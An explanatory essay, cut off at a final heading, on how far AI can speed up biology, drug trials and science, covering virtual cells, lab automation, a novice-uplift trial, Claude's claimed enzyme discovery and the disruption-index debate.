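Biologists cannot reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a particular plant gene, and McCarty writes that nobody really knows without trying it. More than a hundred scientists, at the Arc Institute, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and elsewhere, are trying to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to answer such questions. An early version might take the RNA molecules in a cell at one moment and predict how they will change by the next.

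Such a model would be useful because no laboratory could switch off every combination of genes. *E. coli* has about 4,400 protein-coding genes, which make 9.7 million pairs and 14 billion groups of three. The model would have to learn from a small sample of these combinations and predict the rest.

The simplest way to predict the effect of changing two genes is to combine their separate effects. If switching off gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and switching off gene B triples it, then switching off both should raise it sixfold, assuming A and B don't interact. By 2025, comparisons had found that baselines about this simple rivalled deep networks trained on data from very large numbers of cells. So those networks had learned little about interactions, which are the main reason for wanting a virtual cell.

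Interactions within a cell can change the effect of deleting a gene. *Akt1* is a major gene in cell growth, but when scientists deleted it in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the other 60% appeared normal. Cells often survive such losses because related proteins do the missing protein's job.

Part of the difficulty is the data. A given protein sequence usually folds into much the same shape, so an archive of structures is close to a list of questions with their answers. A cell's response, by contrast, depends on its type, surroundings and history, and most methods capture only one moment. Researchers usually can't compare the same cell's RNA before and after a change, because reading it kills the cell. A newer technique, Live-seq, keeps the cell alive by drawing off only a tiny amount of its fluid. Amodei, who used to measure proteins himself, has complained that even very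 large protein datasets leave out which cells the proteins came from and at what stage of the cells' lives.

Models have done better on narrower questions about cells. Cultivarium, a non-profit laboratory, trained a model to predict from a microbe's genome how to grow it, even if nobody has grown it before. The model was right about oxygen tolerance 92% of the time and about the best temperature 73% of the time. Researchers can use the temperature prediction to choose which temperature to try first, but they still need to run the experiment because the prediction is wrong about a quarter of the time.

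McCarty concludes that computation alone cannot produce a virtual cell, because biologists first have to learn much more about real cells. Language models still can't supply measurements that nobody has made, although they have improved greatly since he wrote that. If he is right, the fastest way to make simulations that can replace experiments is to run many more experiments first.

### Making the experiments themselves faster

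McCarty thinks the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology because it limits how many ideas researchers can test. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week. Faster-growing bacteria could shorten some of this delay. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* needs. Researchers might also find ways to copy DNA without living cells.

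Cost limits experiments as much as time does. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but it stopped falling in 2020. Each amino acid in a protein takes three letters of DNA to encode, so at that price the DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids costs about $300, and the DNA for a thousand such designs costs about $300,000. An AI that produces designs almost for free increases this bill because there are more designs to make and test. McCarty argues that people could solve most of these problems without AI, though probably more slowly.

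Robots are another way to run more experiments. Adaptyv Bio, which took part in the tests of Claude's protein designs, describes a loop in which a general AI model plans the work, specialised models design the molecules and an automated laboratory tests them. The results then guide the next round. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, claims to get from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman noticed that only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company saved time by building its own animal facility, getting its procedures approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. However, a 24-hour loop can measure only effects that appear within a day.

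Automated laboratories help most where researchers can standardise the specimens and procedures, as DeBardeleben notes. Much of biology is harder to standardise. Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, has described a project at his London laboratory that kept failing for six months until the team found that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find the problem, a robot would have had to notice an oily film on the liquid and recognise that it didn't belong there. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that he had looked at the available robots and did not think they were close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

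For now, AI speeds up the work around an experiment more than the experiment itself. In one case that Anthropic published, Claude analysed the measurements from a chemical sample within 25 minutes. A chemist takes 30 minutes to an hour to do this by hand, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement, so most of that time must have gone on something other than analysis. Claude also suggested a test to confirm the result, which the laboratory had run three days earlier.

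AI can also help laboratories choose what to test. Robin, a FutureHouse system that identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, ranks drug candidates before anyone tests them. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggested checking such rankings by testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones. If the low-ranked candidates work as often, the ranking saves no experiments.

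### Can AI teach a beginner to do the experiment?

Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a dish of cells free of germs or judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help beginners who lack those skills. They mainly wanted to know whether AI might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but their results are also relevant to how far written advice can replace practice.

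Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned the participants to two groups: 77 could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 could use the internet without AI. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble two pieces of DNA and produce a virus that carries a gene for a glowing protein. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

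Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached every step but one. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

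The headline result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They combined all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a slight handicap or a large benefit, but it makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely for these people and these models.

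The trial can't show how much AI helps an experienced biologist, who would know which questions to ask and could spot a wrong sequence. It also used mid-2025 models, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice with them. Repeating the trial with late-2026 models would show whether the main obstacle was the wrong sequences or the lack of practice. In 2025, participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which suggests that more advice of the same kind would not have helped much.

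### The enzyme system that Claude found

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the discovery was made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery is a good example of what AI can do with existing data. The announcement set off a dispute about who had found what.

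Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of genetic sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic says this would take an expert weeks or months. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, roughly ten working years for one person, so the speed came from running them in parallel.

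Ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they can overlook anything odd that falls outside those features. One of the agents read the DNA itself and noticed an unusual series of repeats, each about 200 letters long, next to the enzyme's gene and a gene for an unknown protein. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the family ART in their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work and found that the repeats were highly active when the virus infected bacteria.

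Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. His group told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years. The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), and Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation. Anthropic denied training the model on users' conversations.

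Mestre told CNN that information about his work might have reached the model through training, but he thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had known more and given more direction than the word "autonomous" suggests, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported in October. He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors were senior molecular biologists and its lead author had worked in Doudna's laboratory.

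Outsiders can't settle this from what Anthropic has published. The records of the agents' work can show how Claude found the repeats, but not everything it was trained on or why its users pointed it at this family of enzymes. If a model trained before Mestre shared his drafts found the same pattern from the same instructions, his first explanation would be much less likely. Independent discovery is also common in science, and Amodei said that a team at Stanford had described a comparable but distinct system.

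Nobody at Anthropic knows yet what ART does. It resembles CRISPR, so it might edit genes, and Anthropic says its first experiments suggest that people could program it. But the virus might use it for something else. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. The agents could not determine ART's function from the DNA sequences alone, so Anthropic's biologists now have to test it in the lab.

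## Can AI shorten the testing of new medicines?

If ART turns out to edit genes, doctors could use it as a treatment only after clinical trials. These trials face both empirical and institutional bottlenecks. Researchers have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and they also have to find the patients, pay for their care and satisfy a regulator.

### From candidate to approved drug

Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases. According to *Artificial Clinic Intelligence (ACI)*, a paper on choosing patients for trials, Phase I typically involves 20 to 100 healthy volunteers and checks the drug's safety and dose. Phase II tests whether the drug works in 100 to 300 patients. Phase III measures its effect in several hundred to several thousand patients, often at many hospitals. The company then applies for approval from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration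 (FDA).

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) calculates success rates from 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, counting a drug separately for each disease. The last column of the table applies those rates to 1,000 programmes.

| Stage | Share that succeeds | Programmes left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
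| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of the biological idea in patients. A molecule can be safe and block its intended protein, yet do nothing for the patient if that protein wasn't driving the disease. A larger number of programmes stop in Phase I, partly because all of them start there and partly because Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor explains that companies now often enrol patients in Phase I and look for early signs of benefit, so they abandon some ineffective drugs sooner.

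The process has also been getting slower. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and sells data about them, puts the median length of clinical development at ten years in 2025 (*Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval*, 2026). Its research director, Roland, blames longer trials, slow enrolment and longer gaps between one trial and the next (*IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, 2026). The gaps alone grew by three months (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026).

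ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, cites an older estimate of about 95 months for the clinical phase and 31 months for the work before it. If AI eliminated those 31 months, the total would fall from 126 months to 95, making the process only about 1.3 times as fast.

### Amodei's case for faster approval

In his June essay, Amodei predicted that AI will lead to many more drug candidates, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully and some that are entirely new types of therapy. He said drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the FDA's or the European Medicines Agency's pipeline, partly because the agencies assume that candidates often don't work and often have serious safety problems when they do. Without reform, he wrote, AI "will simply jam or overload this system."

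Amodei asked regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulation or analysis in place of particular steps in testing. Companies could then drop the old tests as soon as the substitutes worked. He thought AI might predict how a drug moves through the body, whether it is poisonous and which dose is best. He suggested it might also replace some of the untreated patients in a trial with data from earlier patients, and find early signs of benefit in conditions that progress slowly, such as ageing and neurodegeneration.

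He also expects many treatments to work very well "out of the blue" and doesn't want regulators to greet them with "excessive skepticism". He acknowledged that reform must not lead to snake-oil drugs or widespread safety incidents.

Statistically, regulators can reasonably ask for less evidence about each drug when more of the candidates are likely to work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates work, and that each trial detects a working drug 80% of the time and wrongly favours a useless one 2.5% of the time. Then 80 working drugs and about 22 useless ones will pass, so more than a fifth of the successes are false. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates work, 400 working drugs and about 12 useless ones will pass, so only about 3% of the successes are false. But AI developers first have to show through trials that their candidates are better.

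Amodei has delays in distribution in mind as well as delays in approval. In the February interview with Patel, he gave the examples of polio and the COVID vaccines, which took a year and a half to reach everyone. He worried more about poor countries than rich ones, because markets in poor countries work badly and people there often can't get medicines that already exist. He thinks regulators in rich countries struggle to stop a product that is clearly the best available and can make a lot of money.

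### What a better drug does to a trial

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Asimov Press, 2026), Teslo accuses Amodei of confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project that campaigns for more clinical trials. She argues that recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites takes time however good the drug is. Hospitals still need deliveries of temperature-sensitive vials, and it still takes time for patients to metabolise the drug and for any side effects to appear.

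Teslo says Amodei forecast that trials will take one year. In the transcript, Patel supposes this for the sake of argument, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, within limits. Teslo's distinction is still good, although a drug's quality does affect how long a trial takes, because it affects how many patients the trial needs.

Suppose that a share p₁ of untreated patients have a heart attack within a year, and that a drug lowers this share to p₂. A standard formula for the number of patients needed in each arm of the trial (one arm takes the drug and the other does not) is

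n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist at 5%. The 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size.

A trial needs 906 patients per arm if the drug cuts the rate from 20% to 15%, but only 76 if the drug cuts it from 20% to 5%. If the hospitals together recruit 50 patients a month, recruitment takes about 36 months for the first trial and about three for the second. Each trial must then follow its last patient for a year, so the two last about 48 and 15 months. The trial of the better drug takes less than a third as long, but an even better drug could save at most three more months, because the year of follow-up would remain.

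Teslo notes that researchers can stop a trial early if the first results are overwhelming, but she does not consider this a general solution. Stopping early also leaves less evidence about whether the benefit lasts.

Small trials also miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial with 76 treated patients has only a 7% chance of including a case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 treated patients. Regulators therefore have a reason to ask for more patients even when a drug obviously works.

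A trial needs many more patients when the outcome is rare. Cutting a rate from 2% to 1.5% is proportionally the same as cutting it from 20% to 15%, but detecting it takes about 10,800 patients per arm. Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, has this problem because even high-risk patients don't break bones very often. Its Phase III trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

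Osteoporosis is Teslo's best evidence that better drug candidates alone are not enough. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of the disease, a rat without ovaries. In the figures she uses, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. She blames the cost of proving that a drug prevents fractures. Competition from older drugs may also deter investors, but the high success rate has not been enough to attract them.

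The length of trials also affects which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted quick, indirect measures of benefit in about 92% of blood cancer approvals, but only about half of those for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment in research by 7 to 23%. If AI improves drugs but trials remain slow, Teslo expects investment to go to diseases whose trials give quick results, and progress on ageing and other slow conditions to lag behind.

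### Can data replace some of the patients?

An anonymous biologist gives the most hostile response to Amodei's list of simulations in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, asking whether he thinks drug companies are too inept to have considered these ideas already. A company about to spend $100 million on a Phase III trial already has a strong incentive to choose the dose carefully, so more thinking should bring little improvement. In the biologist's view, the real constraint is that researchers have to learn slowly from living bodies. Even if a perfect drug for a disease exists among the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, it may not be possible to find it by reasoning.

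This warning is fair for ideas that companies have had the money and motive to try. But a company can have reason to choose the best dose and still be unable to predict it. Amodei was also asking regulators to set standards in advance for methods that may soon work, and little would be lost if those methods failed.

The dispute over comparison groups is easier to settle. A normal trial assigns patients at random to receive the drug or not, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. A "synthetic control arm" replaces the untreated group with records of earlier patients. In the heart attack example, this would cut enrolment from 1,812 patients to 906. But if ordinary care has improved since those records were made, and the heart attack rate among untreated patients has fallen from 20% to 15%, a useless drug would appear to prevent a quarter of heart attacks. The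 same error would matter much less for a drug that cut the rate to 5%. Synthetic controls are therefore safest for drugs with very large effects, the kind that Amodei expects AI to produce.

Such methods also need data from people, which are hard to get. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan cites the start-up Unlearn.AI, which uses past trials to build synthetic control groups for diseases such as Alzheimer's. Mahajan works for Noetik, a company that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug. He says trial teams often measure only one or two things in a blood or tissue sample and may then throw it away. Companies are also reluctant to share what they have kept.

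Artera AI overcame this problem by using stored samples from other companies' Phase III trials to build a test that predicts which prostate cancer patients will respond to a hormone treatment. The FDA approved the test. Mahajan thinks choosing patients better could matter more than finding more drug candidates, which he says are rarely in short supply. About 95% of cancer drugs fail. If that fell to 70%, companies would need about three or four attempts per success instead of 20. He admits it isn't obvious that any of this work has brought benefits yet.

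Surrogate endpoints, early measurements that predict how patients will do later, could save the most time. A trial might measure bone density after a year or two instead of waiting for fractures. The surrogate has to be reliable, because a drug could in principle make bones denser without making them harder to break. AI could search old trials for better surrogates, but Teslo's example suggests that analysis is often not the obstacle. Getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. She blames data scattered among companies, a slow and opaque approval process, and weak incentives to pay for something that every competitor could use.

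An article on cancer in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, describes a circular problem. AI could help validate markers that make trials faster, but its training data must come from trials that run at today's speed. Somebody has to wait five years at least once to learn whether a treatment keeps cancer away for that long. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gave the more extreme example of measuring primate lifespans, which no laboratory can do at scale.

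AI can already look for a connection between an early marker and the final outcome if old trials recorded both, as Artera's test shows. If nobody recorded the marker, the first trial to do so will take as long as the disease takes to reach that outcome.

### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

No AI-designed drug had received full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a software vendor's review of the field. Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, may be close. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. The Japanese company Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion in 2022.

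Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports that zasocitinib's two main Phase III trials enrolled 1,801 patients. After 16 weeks, 61.3% of patients on zasocitinib in one trial and 51.9% in the other had improved by at least 90% on a standard scale. The figures were 5% and 4% on placebo, and 16.8% and 15.9% on apremilast, an older pill, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). In June 2026, zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, a rival that acts on the same protein. Takeda announced in September that the FDA had accepted its application and would aim to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

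By the formula above, about ten patients per arm would have been enough to show that zasocitinib works better than a placebo. Takeda submitted results from nearly 3,000 patients, including comparisons with apremilast and a study of long-term safety. The main outcome took 16 weeks to measure, but at least four years will have passed between Takeda's purchase of the drug and the FDA's decision. So testing and review can take years even when a drug works extremely well and its effect can be measured quickly.

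Sotyktu had already shown that blocking this protein helps, so zasocitinib is evidence that AI can help design a good molecule, but not that it can find a new cause of disease to target. Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can find a new target, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein it acts on, called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that stiffens the lungs and typically kills within two to four years.

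*A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, on the anonymous website Rentosertib Tracker, reports that the Phase IIa trial of rentosertib had 71 patients and that the gain in lung capacity was 98.4 millilitres. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators called for longer trials in larger and more varied groups of patients. Rentosertib is now entering a 52-week Phase III trial in China, according to PharmaVoice.

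Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* claims that AI has cut the average time between starting a project and choosing a drug candidate to 13 months, compared with two and a half to four years in the industry. The 17 to 35 months saved all come before the first trial, so Phase III will still take 52 weeks.

Across larger groups of drugs, AI-enabled programmes have done better than others in Phase I but not in Phase II. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies' programmes without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* discusses an earlier analysis that found success rates of 80 to 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. The review's explanation is that AI has become good at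 designing molecules with drug-like properties but has not yet made it easier to tell which biological ideas are right.

Both samples are small, and AI may not be the cause of even the Phase I advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If the advantage is real and spread to the whole industry, raising Phase I success from 47.3% to 75%, then 106 of every 1,000 programmes would reach approval instead of 67. Doubling the Phase II success rate instead would raise the number to 134. AI has not yet produced the higher Phase II success rate that would justify Amodei's request for less scepticism.

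More evidence is coming. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase I.

liangchang's *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology* argues that AI will at first draw companies towards targets that others have already proved, because using a new technology on an untested target means taking two risks at once. More than 300 clinical programmes already aim at one proved target, a protein called CD19. If this is right, part of the jam Amodei describes will be similar drugs competing for the same patients, and faster approval would not add many new kinds of treatment.

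liangchang's example of a real advance is daraxonrasib, which recently raised median survival in advanced pancreatic cancer from 6.7 to 13.2 months. Scientists had known since the early 1980s that its target, RAS, drives cancer, but needed 40 years to work out how to drug it. Better molecular design might have shortened that search. It could not have shortened the wait to see how long the patients lived.

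### Waiting for the body and waiting for permission

The delays in testing a drug have different causes, and a reform that removes one may leave the others untouched.

| Delay | Main cause | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the outcome | Biology | A reliable early marker |
| Detecting rare harms | Biology and statistics | Treating more patients at once |
| Finding patients | Logistics and money | More hospitals, better matching, larger drug effects |
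| Gaps between trials | Planning, funding and permission | Preparing the next trial early |
| Permission to start | Rules | A simpler procedure for low-risk trials |
| Final review | Rules | More staff, better tools, priority for important drugs |

The FDA has begun to change some of its rules. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out required animal tests for antibody drugs and replace them partly with computer models of toxicity. This is close to one item on Amodei's list. That June it announced vouchers that promise selected companies a final review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. It has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and Roland notes that its leaders have named AI a top priority. Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer.

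These changes address only a small part of the delay. Cutting the final review from 12 months to two would save less than a tenth of a ten-year process, and more than nine in ten programmes already pass that review. Fewer animal tests would shorten the stage before the first trial in people, which is where AI has saved the most time so far.

Teslo would rather speed up the start of early trials. In the United States, a company usually needs both an ethics board's approval and a submission to the FDA before it can give a new drug to people. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast. That is weak evidence for the exact figure, but the procedures do differ, and the difference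 is unrelated to how long a body takes to respond to a drug.

Her larger reason is that early trials teach researchers how a drug behaves in people, while Phase III mainly confirms whether it works. AI models for drug development are trained mostly on data from cells and animals, which imitate human disease imperfectly. More small human trials would give the models the data they need to improve Phase II success. Transformer sums up the disagreement as one between Teslo, who wants more and faster early trials, and Amodei, who wants less demanding trials. The two reforms are compatible, but Teslo's does not require AI drugs to have been shown to work first.

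Amodei used the COVID vaccines as an example of delay, but they also show how fast testing can go when nearly everything favours it. Governments paid for doses before the results were in, companies overlapped the phases of their trials, and regulators examined data as they arrived. The virus was also spreading so widely that enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccines worked. Governments, companies and regulators could take the same steps for an Alzheimer's drug, but its trials would still have to wait for patients to decline.

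## How do journals, funders and research careers affect what AI adds to science?

Drug regulators hold back only the research that ends in a treatment, but almost all research depends on journals, funders and employers. These institutions also decide what earns a scientist a job or a grant, which affects what scientists will use AI for.

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI might even make matters worse. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production–progress paradox. A tool that helps people write more papers could therefore widen the gap between publication and progress. They compared this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is holding up traffic.

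### Have more papers brought more progress?

Nobody can measure scientific progress directly, so Narayanan and Kapoor collected indirect evidence. In one survey, scientists compared Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the older ones about as important as the later ones, although science had grown enormously. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that output per researcher had fallen in semiconductors, farming and medicine. About 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. This could mean that great discoveries had become rarer or that people took longer to recognise them.

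These signs mostly concern progress per paper or per researcher. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the decline in these measures very clear but concede that the trend in total progress is less clear. The signs also don't show what is causing the decline, and AI's effect depends heavily on the cause. If scientists have already made the easy discoveries, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed in their model, science needs more effort and AI can supply it. If the large number of papers is itself the cause, AI could make the slowdown worse.

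Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards the second explanation, because new tools and fields keep opening up easy problems. They cite Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes very many papers, attention goes to the ones that are already famous. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each read 100 papers a year. If the field publishes 10,000 papers, each gets ten readers on average. If it publishes 100,000, the average falls to one, and more than a third of the papers would get none if researchers chose at random. Researchers actually choose by reputation, so unfamiliar ideas would get even fewer readers. AI summaries might let researchers cover more papers, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that existing search tools such as Google Scholar have concentrated attention further.

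### Is science becoming less disruptive?

Their best-known evidence is a 2023 study in *Nature* by Michael Park, then a doctoral student, and two colleagues. They examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that both had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. Their measure, the CD index, depends on how later authors cite a paper in the five years after it appears:

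CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later authors have stopped mentioning the earlier work, presumably because the new paper made it irrelevant.

If F is 30, B is 10 and R is 60, the score is 0.2. If the database has lost the paper's reference list, it can't count any paper as citing those references. B and R then fall to 0, all 40 papers that cite the paper count towards F, and the score rises to 1.

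Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that missing references had produced false disruptiveness scores on a large scale. They found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1, which a bug in the plotting software had hidden from the original charts. Most of these had no references recorded in the database, but when Holst and colleagues opened a random sample of the documents, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references. Databases have become more complete over time, so these false scores have become rarer, and the average would have fallen even if science had not changed. Without the false scores, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

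The original team replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) that the decline remains after the correction. When they removed every work without references from the critics' database, average disruptiveness still dropped by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. The sample included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which wouldn't be expected to cite anything.

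Part of the disagreement may come from the two sides using different scales. Most papers have similar scores, so a small change in score moves a paper a long way in the ranking. Park and colleagues calculate that a change of 0.082 would lift a mid-ranked paper to the 93rd percentile. The same decline can therefore look nearly flat when plotted by score and steep when plotted by rank.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on August 12, 2026. The critics had softened their title to say that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, but their university, VUB in Brussels, still announced that almost all of the decline disappears.

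Others object to the disruption index itself. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, pointed out that reference lists have grown several times longer, which lowers scores because later authors are more likely to cite something on a longer list. They reanalysed the data and claimed that disruptiveness might even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the measure altogether. AlphaFold, for example, does not count as disruptive under the index.

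Park and colleagues list nearly 100 other studies that found a decline. Many of them use some version of the same index and could share its faults, but a few use the wording of texts or economic data instead. One can reasonably doubt how large the decline is. The production–progress argument does not depend on this decline, because Bloom's evidence does not involve citations, and even a steady rate of breakthroughs would lag far behind the growth in papers.

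### What happens to scientists who use AI?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) provides more direct evidence about AI. The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts, then applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. It identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) as using AI. The table gives the main results and the comparison behind each.

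| Result | Comparison |
|---|---|
| 3.02 times more papers and 4.84 times more citations a year | Scientists who use AI and scientists who don't |
| Project leader 1.37 years sooner (after 7.33 years instead of 8.70) | Junior scientists who use AI and those who don't |
| 4.63% narrower range of topics | Batches of AI papers and batches of other papers |
| 22% less follow-on engagement | Later work that cites AI papers and later work that cites other papers |

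Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then measuring how wide an area each batch of papers covered. The comparison supports the claim that AI papers cluster more than other papers do. Hao and colleagues go further in their summary, writing that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, and cpwalker takes the 4.63% as a net narrowing of the scientific frontier. But AI papers make up under 1% of the literature, so they could hardly have narrowed the whole of it.

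"Follow-on engagement" measures how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other, not how much scientists work together. Hao and colleagues think low engagement leads to overlapping research, because people who build on the same AI paper take little notice of one another's work.

The career results may partly reflect who takes up AI. Ambitious people in well-equipped laboratories might have adopted it first and would have published more anyway. The method also identifies AI users only from their papers, so people who write more papers have more chances to count as users. If AI methods appeared in 0.75% of papers at random, someone with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of at least one AI paper, compared with 2% for someone with three. AI users would then look much more productive even if AI had done nothing for them.

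Hao and colleagues still found the advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, so selection is less likely to explain all of it. But they acknowledge that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage". Most of their data also predates ChatGPT, and the most common methods in it were older ones, such as image-recognition networks. Their results for language models are preliminary.

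They found that AI work clusters on topics with more available data. The prominence of a topic's earlier research and its priority for funders had almost nothing to do with how much AI work it attracted. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce, are therefore likely to attract less of it.

AI projects also had smaller teams, with an average of two junior scientists instead of nearly three. Computational work may need fewer people. But if the pattern spreads, fewer beginners will learn how to do research by joining a team.

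### What careers and grants reward

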